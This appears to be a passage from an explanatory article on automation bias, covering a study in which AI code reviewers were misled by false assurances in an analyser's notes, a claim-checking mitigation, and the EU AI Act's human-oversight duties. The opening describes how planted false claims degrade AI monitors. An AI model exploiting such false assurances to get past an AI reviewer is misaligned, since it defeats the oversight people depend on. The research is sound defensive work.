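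Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction improved results on the first set of code but failed on new examples. Having the model check each of the analyser's claims against the code in a separate step, and then see which ones were false, worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. The extra step takes more computing time.

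The study covers isolated C and C++ functions, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models working on whole projects. Practitioners who use one AI to check another can measure the effect in their own systems by planting false assurances, just as they would plant faults for people to find.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Providers are the organizations that develop such systems or put them on the market under their own name. High-risk systems include many of those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

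Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model can be both provider and deployer.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

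Awareness alone is probably not enough. The students who had just learned about automation bias still followed 43 per cent of wrong instructions, and missed as many unannounced events as anyone else. Awareness is also hard for a regulator to inspect, and a provider might claim that a paragraph in the manual fulfils the duty. Kahn and colleagues' paper on AI safety traces automation bias to technical design and organizations as well as users, and reminding users about the bias does not address organizational causes such as an employer's deadlines.

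Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* criticizes the assumption that transparency, explanations and human review largely solve the accountability problem. It describes research in which people came to rely on a system and got worse at detecting even obvious errors. A person can therefore be formally in charge of a system while losing the ability to correct it.

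Article 14 is also about oversight while a system is in use, so it does not cover a data scientist who misreads a chart before launch. Other parts of the Act, however, require providers to examine their training data and test their systems.

Article 14 requires more than awareness in one case, when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate confirmation matters because the students who watched the same screen together missed as much as those who worked alone.
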